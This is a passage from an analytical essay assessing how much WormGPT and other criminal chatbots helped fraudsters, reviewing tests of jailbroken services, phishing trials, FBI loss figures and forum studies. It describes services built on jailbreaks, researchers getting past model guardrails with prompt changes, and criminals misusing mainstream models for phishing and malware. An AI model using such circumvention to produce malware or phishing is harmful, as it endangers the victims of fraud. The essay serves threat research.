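The paper's dollar figures are almost certainly wrong. They imply that the average Bitcoin customer paid $992, well over the €550 price of a year's access, and that the average Ethereum customer paid $27, less than half the lowest monthly price of €60. They also imply that one bitcoin was worth about $111,000, but Roberts (2023), in *Bitcoin breaks $30,000 as ETF rumors swirl*, reported it passing $30,000 in October 2023.

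On 13 October, the day after the team's search of the forums ended, one bitcoin cost $26,745 and one ether $1,543, according to Forkast. These prices nearly match the paper's totals for the two addresses. Lin and colleagues seem to have reported the price of a single coin instead of the value of all the payments.

At those prices, WormGPT's two addresses received about $10,000. The payments were probably worth somewhat more when customers made them, since ether had just fallen to a seven-month low. The corrected averages also fit the price list much better. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* gives $70 as the lowest price for WormGPT, close to the average Ethereum payment of $65. The average Bitcoin payment of $239 could come from a mix of monthly and yearly customers.

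The lower total also fits better with the €24,290 that Portuguese prosecutors wanted to confiscate for all three of the developer's programs, since $28,325 from WormGPT alone would have exceeded that amount.

The 84 recorded payments are fewer than the 200 customers the developer claimed to Krebs on Security, but the claim could still be true, because the record starts three weeks after sales began and customers may have paid in other ways.

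Money was still arriving on 12 September, more than a month after the developer announced the closure. The paper does not include how much arrived after the announcement or how the team established who controlled the addresses. The money may have gone to the developer, a reseller, darkstux or an impostor, and the total could include the researchers' own payment.

### The quality tests

The team tested the nine services with 31 requests copied from the sellers' demonstrations. Twenty-one were for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites. The team made each request three times.

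An answer first had to be in the right format, so a request for an email had to produce an email. Code then had to compile into a program without errors, and a website had to display in a browser. An email had to score 12 or less on the Gunning Fog index, a readability formula that gives easier text a lower score. Finally, the answer had to escape detection. The team ran code and websites through VirusTotal, which checks files with many security products at once, and emails through a spam filter called OOPSpam. The percentages below are the share of all answers that passed every stage.

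| Service | Price | Model | Code | Emails | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 63% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 52% | 27% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 22% | 0% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 13% | 0% |
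| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 19% | 0% | 13% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | 27% |

EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all ran on GPT-3.5, but their scores for code were 67, 19 and 5 percent, respectively. The difference probably came mostly from the jailbreaks. XXXGPT produced output formatted as code only 14 percent of the time, so a customer paying $90 a month would usually have got no program.

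WolfGPT scored far higher than the other services on phishing emails, but the test used only five requests, each made three times, so its 67 percent represents about ten emails. Its emails were unusually short, averaging 67 words against 196 for the other services, and so contained fewer of the words that OOPSpam checks for. This helped them get past the filter, but it does not mean they would have persuaded anyone.

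Lin and colleagues found no clear link between price and quality. BadGPT was among the most expensive services and one of the worst, while Evil-GPT did much better for $10. Their other example, that WolfGPT is cheaper than FreedomGPT, is less convincing. FreedomGPT charges $10 for 100 messages, so a customer would have to send 1,500 messages to spend the $150 that WolfGPT costs. Nine services that charge in such different ways are too few to settle the question.

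Code that compiles and escapes detection may still do nothing harmful. Two security professionals therefore examined 30 programs and 30 websites that had passed every stage, from both the paid services and the free bots. They judged four of the programs and three of the websites harmless. The others included programs for deleting files and stealing browser cookies.

### Attacks on known vulnerabilities

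In a harder test, the team asked the services to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a particular software flaw. The targets were two published flaws in VICIdial, a program used by call centres. Both flaws allow SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects ordinary text. The nine services produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled. The team ran all 22 against a vulnerable installation of VICIdial, and none worked.

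Only five of the 22 contained an SQL injection. Many of the others just printed a description of the flaw or downloaded the web page about it.

The team then tried 39 programs, including 17 written for a flaw in a Siemens product, on WebGoat, a practice system with deliberate weaknesses. Seven succeeded, all from XXXGPT and BadGPT. In the first version of the paper, written before they had a copy of VICIdial to attack, Lin and colleagues counted these seven as successful exploits of the named flaws and reported a success rate of 5.6 percent. They corrected this in the final version. The services could sometimes produce a textbook attack of the right type, but they could not adapt it to a real target.

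### The user study

The team also tested whether people could recognise the chatbots' phishing. They recruited adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them $1 each. After discarding 17 responses that were incomplete or took less than two minutes, they had 83 participants, nearly all of whom already knew what phishing was.

Each participant saw nine emails and nine websites, drawn at random from a collection with equal numbers of chatbot-written phishing, older phishing and genuine examples. The older phishing predated the release of GPT-3.5, to make sure that no chatbot had written it. Participants answered "Yes", "No" or "Sort of" when asked whether each item was phishing.

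| | Judged to be phishing | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-written phishing emails | 78% | 246 |
| Older phishing emails | 69% | 251 |
| Chatbot-written phishing websites | 73% | 266 |
| Older phishing websites | 58% | 240 |
| Genuine websites | 45% | 241 |

Participants were thus better at spotting the chatbots' work than older phishing, though the gap is clearer for websites than for emails. The gap for emails could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 percentage points even if every answer were independent, and the real uncertainty is larger because each person judged several emails.

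The table leaves out genuine emails because the paper's figures for them are inconsistent. The paper reports that participants took 93 of 250 genuine emails for phishing and gives this as 39.2 percent, but 93 of 250 is 37.2 percent. On either figure, participants mistook more than a third of the genuine emails for phishing. They had been asked to look for phishing, unlike a clerk reading email at work, so the recognition rates are weak evidence of how many people would be fooled there.

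The participants also lacked some of the usual clues, because the chatbots did not supply sender addresses or working links and the team left these out of all the emails and websites. In practice, a sender's address can expose a well-written email or make a poor one believable. The sample email in the questionnaire, a warning about a Tesla account, had "[Link]" in place of a link.

The requests sellers used in their demonstrations may explain much of the chatbots' poor results. About 77 percent of the chatbot-written emails urgently demanded account details, a password reset or a transfer of money, and participants often gave this urgency as their reason for suspicion. Only 30 percent of the older emails did so, and most of the others tried to get the reader to open an attachment or contact the sender. A fraudster who asked the same chatbot for a less urgent email might have done better.

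Finally, the team looked for signs that criminals had used the chatbots' output. VirusTotal had no earlier record of any of the malicious programs the services had written. None of 71 recent phishing emails or 36,343 phishing web pages closely resembled the chatbots' versions. But a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, and 71 emails are a tiny sample of the world's phishing, so criminals could have been using these services without the team finding evidence of it.

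## How much the chatbots helped criminals

Whether WormGPT and its rivals mattered depends on their uplift, meaning how much more a criminal could do with them than with what was already available. In 2023, a fraudster writing in a language he spoke badly could also use ChatGPT, free jailbreaks, open models such as GPT-J, translation software and phishing templates that criminals had shared for years. Almost any chatbot would have been more useful to him than no help at all, but WormGPT gave him uplift only if he stole more or faster with it than he would have with these alternatives.

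Nobody is known to have run that comparison with real criminals. The Indiana University team came closest when it found that code from the paid services was much like code from free jailbreaks. This is consistent with the WormGPT developer's admission that a jailbroken ChatGPT would do as well.

Press coverage often confused the usefulness of criminal chatbots with two other questions. One is how much LLMs in general help fraudsters, which could be a great deal even if every criminal chatbot was worthless. The other is whether novices gain more than experts. If they do, the tools would bring new people into fraud instead of saving time for those already in it.

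### The case for concern

Writing for SlashNext, Daniel Kelley argued that faultless grammar would let less skilled people attempt BEC. He was right about the grammar, but any good LLM can supply it. His point about skill is weaker, because someone attempting BEC also needs to know who pays whom at the target company and have a bank account from which he can withdraw the money before anyone freezes it. WormGPT helped mainly with the email. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas argue that most cybercrime already relies on ready-made tools, and that a key barrier to its growth is tedious work such as administration and getting the money out.

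In 2025, after testing WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT, Unit 42 argued that unskilled attackers could run large campaigns of better quality than before. It also argued that researching a target, writing the email and producing simple code took minutes instead of hours or days. It wrote that WormGPT 4's emails were far more likely to get past both filters and people.

Unit 42 did not measure how much the chatbots helped criminals. It did not report sending the chatbots' emails to anyone, timing an attack or giving the same requests to a mainstream model. It concluded that attackers "are actively using malicious LLMs", but it based this on its own tests, the sellers' marketing and the size of their followings. It did not describe an attack in which anyone had used either product.

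Both companies sell defences, and Unit 42 advertises a security assessment and an incident-response team near the top of its report. This commercial interest doesn't invalidate their arguments, but neither company made the comparison that might have shown the threat to be small.

### The sceptics of 2023 and 2024

Sancho and Ciancaglini concluded in August 2023 that criminals had no real need for a separate LLM, because ChatGPT already worked well enough for them. One of their examples was GoMailPro, a program used mainly by criminals to send spam. Its developer claimed on 17 April 2023, before WormGPT launched, to have added ChatGPT to it for drafting messages.

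Yet the researchers also wrote in the same article that the bar to becoming a cybercriminal had been "tremendously lowered", because programming and foreign languages were no longer barriers. This is hard to reconcile with their main finding, that generative AI had not disrupted the criminal underground. They described developers who used ChatGPT to write code, but did not show that any of them needed it to do so.

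In May 2024, criminals were still adopting AI more slowly than legitimate businesses. TrendAI explained that criminals want an easy life and avoid unnecessary risk, so they adopt a new tool only if it is clearly better than one that already works. "They're slower because they probably don't need it," the researchers said in SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024).

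TrendAI called translation one of the most disruptive features for criminals because it let them target countries whose languages they did not speak. If translation did help, the benefit came from LLMs in general, and it should be measured against older translation software. Sophos quoted a forum user who recommended ChatGPT over Google Translate for targeting other countries, but nobody has measured how much more money the better translations brought in.

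A criminal chatbot could also offer anonymity, which ChatGPT did not. SecurityWeek notes that Microsoft and OpenAI had already profiled state-backed hackers using their questions to ChatGPT and their internet addresses. The Trend Micro researchers thought that companies could do the same with ordinary criminals, though less easily. A service between the customer and OpenAI makes this harder, but the customer has to trust the seller instead, and the anonymity does not make him better at fraud.

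Sophos surveyed four forums in late 2023: Exploit, XSS, BreachForums and Hack Forums. On two of them, it found fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency over a comparable period. Beginners were keen to make malware with chatbots, but often could not get past the guardrails or understand the errors in the code. Members of the more professional forums mostly discussed what might become possible. Sophos said nobody knew how far WormGPT had contributed to real attacks. When Portuguese prosecutors charged its developer two years later, they did not name any attack in which it had been used.

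Forum posts are an imperfect guide to how much chatbots helped criminals. Sophos warned that livelier discussions might be happening in less visible channels. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) point out in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* that criminals may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves and that some posters are undercover security analysts. Hughes, Collier and Thomas found that forums gave them little direct insight into the use of AI in corporate fraud, which they think more professional groups carry out elsewhere. A shortage of posts about AI-written BEC emails is therefore weak evidence that nobody was sending them.

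### Trials with real recipients

In 2023, the security company IBM tested LLM-written phishing directly by sending it to people and counting the clicks. According to ABA Banking Journal (2023), IBM sent fake phishing emails to about 1,600 people at a healthcare organisation. Humans had taken about 16 hours to produce one version, and ChatGPT had produced the other in about five minutes. VentureBeat adds that the team needed only five prompts to produce ChatGPT's email and sent it to 800 workers, so the two groups were presumably about equal in size.

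In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested spear phishing, phishing tailored to a particular person. They recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and email lists at universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Software using OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for information about each target, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. The researchers got around the models' guardrails with simple changes to the prompts.

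| Trial | Who wrote the email | Recipients | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2023 | Human testers | about 800 | 14% |
| | ChatGPT | 800 | 11% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Spammers, toned down by the researchers | about 25 | 12% |
| | Human experts | about 25 | 54% |
| | AI | about 25 | 54% |
| | AI with human help | about 25 | 56% |

The email by IBM's testers beat ChatGPT's by three percentage points, a gap that could just about be chance with groups of this size. The trial also compared only two emails. The human version was headed "Employee Wellness Survey". IBM thought ChatGPT's long subject line, "Unlock your Future: Limited Advancements at Company X", had made people suspicious, but a fraudster could have changed it in seconds.

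In the 2024 trial, AI and human experts each got 54 percent of recipients to click, compared with 12 percent for generic emails, so the increase came mostly from targeting. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, offering a research collaboration in the name of a well-known university. The AI wrote a separate email for each person, using much more detailed research, but did no better. With about 25 people in each group, the true rates could still differ by 20 points or more. The participants had also signed up to receive emails, which probably made them more likely to click than they would be at work.

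AI clearly made the work cheaper in both trials. Heiding and colleagues estimate that it could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences, though this comes from an economic model, not observed crimes. The saving depends on the kind of fraud. IBM's 16 hours of human work, spread over 800 recipients, comes to 72 seconds each, and a fraudster could reuse the same email on thousands more. AI's speed is worth much more to someone who needs a different email for every victim.

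Both trials used ordinary commercial models, not criminal chatbots. The better those models' emails worked, the less reason a fraudster had to pay for WormGPT.

The trials also don't settle how much the chatbots helped novices. Heiding and colleagues' software might let an unskilled fraudster write as well as an expert, while it would only save an expert time. But the researchers built the software themselves, and human experts wrote its prompts. Novices who copied the sellers' sample requests in 2023 might have done worse. In the Indiana University study, people recognised phishing emails produced that way more often than older phishing emails.

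More recent studies have tended to ask people for their opinions, because sending personalised deceptive messages to unsuspecting people raises ethical problems. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers phishing emails that GPT-4o had written using increasing amounts of information about their jobs. At the first level the model had only the person's workplace, and at the fourth it also had the name of a colleague and a project they shared. Each level raised the emails' average convincingness score by 2.4 points out of 100, and the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28 percent.

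The gains were modest, and the participants knew that every email was fake. Wrong or vague details made some emails less believable. *Engineered Persuasion* describes earlier findings on LLM-written phishing as mixed, and mentions a much larger field experiment by Czybik and colleagues, with about 7,700 recipients. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also relied on ratings. One group judged three LLM-written emails and another judged three real phishing emails, with each set mixed with two harmless emails.

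### Losses reported to the FBI

If LLMs had made BEC much easier, losses might have jumped after 2022. Annual reports from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center put the BEC losses reported by victims at about $2.7 billion in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023, $2.8 billion in 2024 and $3 billion in 2025. That is a rise of about 11 percent in three years, before allowing for inflation. Losses had risen by more than that in 2022 alone, from $2.4 billion in 2021, and ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of 2022.

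The trend shows no visible break, but this does not prove that AI had no effect. Fraudsters could have sent many more emails while better filters and quicker banks stopped more of the payments. A few very large thefts, or a change in how many victims report the crime, can also shift the total. Victims can rarely tell how a fraudster wrote an email.

The 2025 edition of the FBI's cybercrime report was the first with a section on AI, which covered 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes little more than $30 million of that to business email compromise (BEC) using AI-written emails or cloned voices, about 1 percent of all BEC losses.

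The FBI said its AI figures could be too low. For business email compromise (BEC) they almost certainly are, because a well-written email gives the victim no reason to mention AI. The FBI did not track AI in 2024, according to PPC Land, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. Even a perfect count of AI-written emails would not show which came from WormGPT and which from ChatGPT.

### What criminals were using by 2026

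Two academic studies have examined more forum discussions than the security companies did in 2023. Hughes, Collier and Thomas gathered 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 for *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* and analysed about 3,200 of them closely. They found no significant evidence of anyone describing success with criminal chatbots, either for learning or for helping beginners build working tools. Most of the discussion was requests for free access, speculation about the future and complaints that the code did not work without expert help.

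The same study contradicts the idea that novices gain most, at least in programming. Forum members who could already program found mainstream chatbots useful for routine tasks, but beginners could not spot or correct the mistakes and were better off with ready-made scripts. One experienced member thought that relying on AI for code quickly ruined a programmer's skills, but conceded that it "seems viable for phishing". Adoption was clearest in spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams, businesses that had depended on automation long before ChatGPT. The three researchers reason that anyone who had found a working method would be selling it or boasting about it. This argument is persuasive for malware tools, which criminals trade openly, but less so for BEC, for the reasons already given.

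Dupont and colleagues studied 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025, including some forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. A security company, Flare Systems, helped them find the threads. The most common theme was the misuse of legal, mainstream AI. ChatGPT came up in 32 threads and WormGPT in 13. Forum members named 27 different criminal products, but only six of them more than twice, and often dismissed the products as scams or jailbroken versions of something else. Some warned that such a service might be a police trap or might secretly copy whatever its customers stole.

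Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still "experimental curiosity". Forum members' ideas for fraud, such as rehearsing a deception with a chatbot or calling victims with synthetic voices, were more promising than their ideas for malware. The researchers also cited early evidence from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that AI makes online scams considerably larger and more profitable, but cautioned that this could reflect a small group of innovators.

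A later review, Sophos' *AI in the underground*, covers posts up to April 2026. It reports that AI had become a prominent topic on criminal forums since 2023, but that only a limited number of criminals used generative AI for social engineering, the manipulation of people that phishing relies on. Since January, Sophos had seen more advertisements seeking to hire or team up with AI specialists. Sellers also offered access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Sophos had not checked whether the AI tools on sale worked as advertised.

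Ciancaglini and Sancho had been more alarmed at the end of 2025, writing that criminal AI had moved "from experimentation to industrialization". Much of their evidence concerns deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people, and it does not show a similar change in written phishing. They also discuss an Anthropic report on a suspected Chinese state-backed group that used Claude to research targets, write spear-phishing messages and develop malicious scripts. They warn against assuming that ordinary criminals have the same needs or skills, but the case does show that even a well-resourced group used a mainstream model.

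The 2023 argument that criminals did not need their own LLM has therefore held up well. Mainstream models have improved a great deal since then, and no criminal group has been able to match them. Guardrails have improved too. Forum members said that jailbreaks usually lasted a week or less from late 2024, and that they had fallen back on weaker open models that no company could update or switch off. In principle, this makes sellers who keep finding new jailbreaks more useful than they were in 2023, when free ones were easy to find, but Hughes, Collier and Thomas saw little sign that customers benefited much from such services.

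Earlier doubts about the quality of AI-written code are out of date. Neither academic study covers 2026, and many of the complaints in them concern much weaker models. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it judged that the model could find software flaws and combine them into attacks about as well as highly skilled human researchers. Sophos found established forum members divided over whether to believe Anthropic's assessment.

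Better models may make less difference to phishing emails, since the models of 2024 already wrote them as well as experts did in Heiding and colleagues' trial. There is more room for improvement in other parts of the fraud, such as researching the target, answering the victim's replies and talking on the phone. Sophos found criminals advertising AI voices for phone fraud, with favourable customer reviews that it had not verified.
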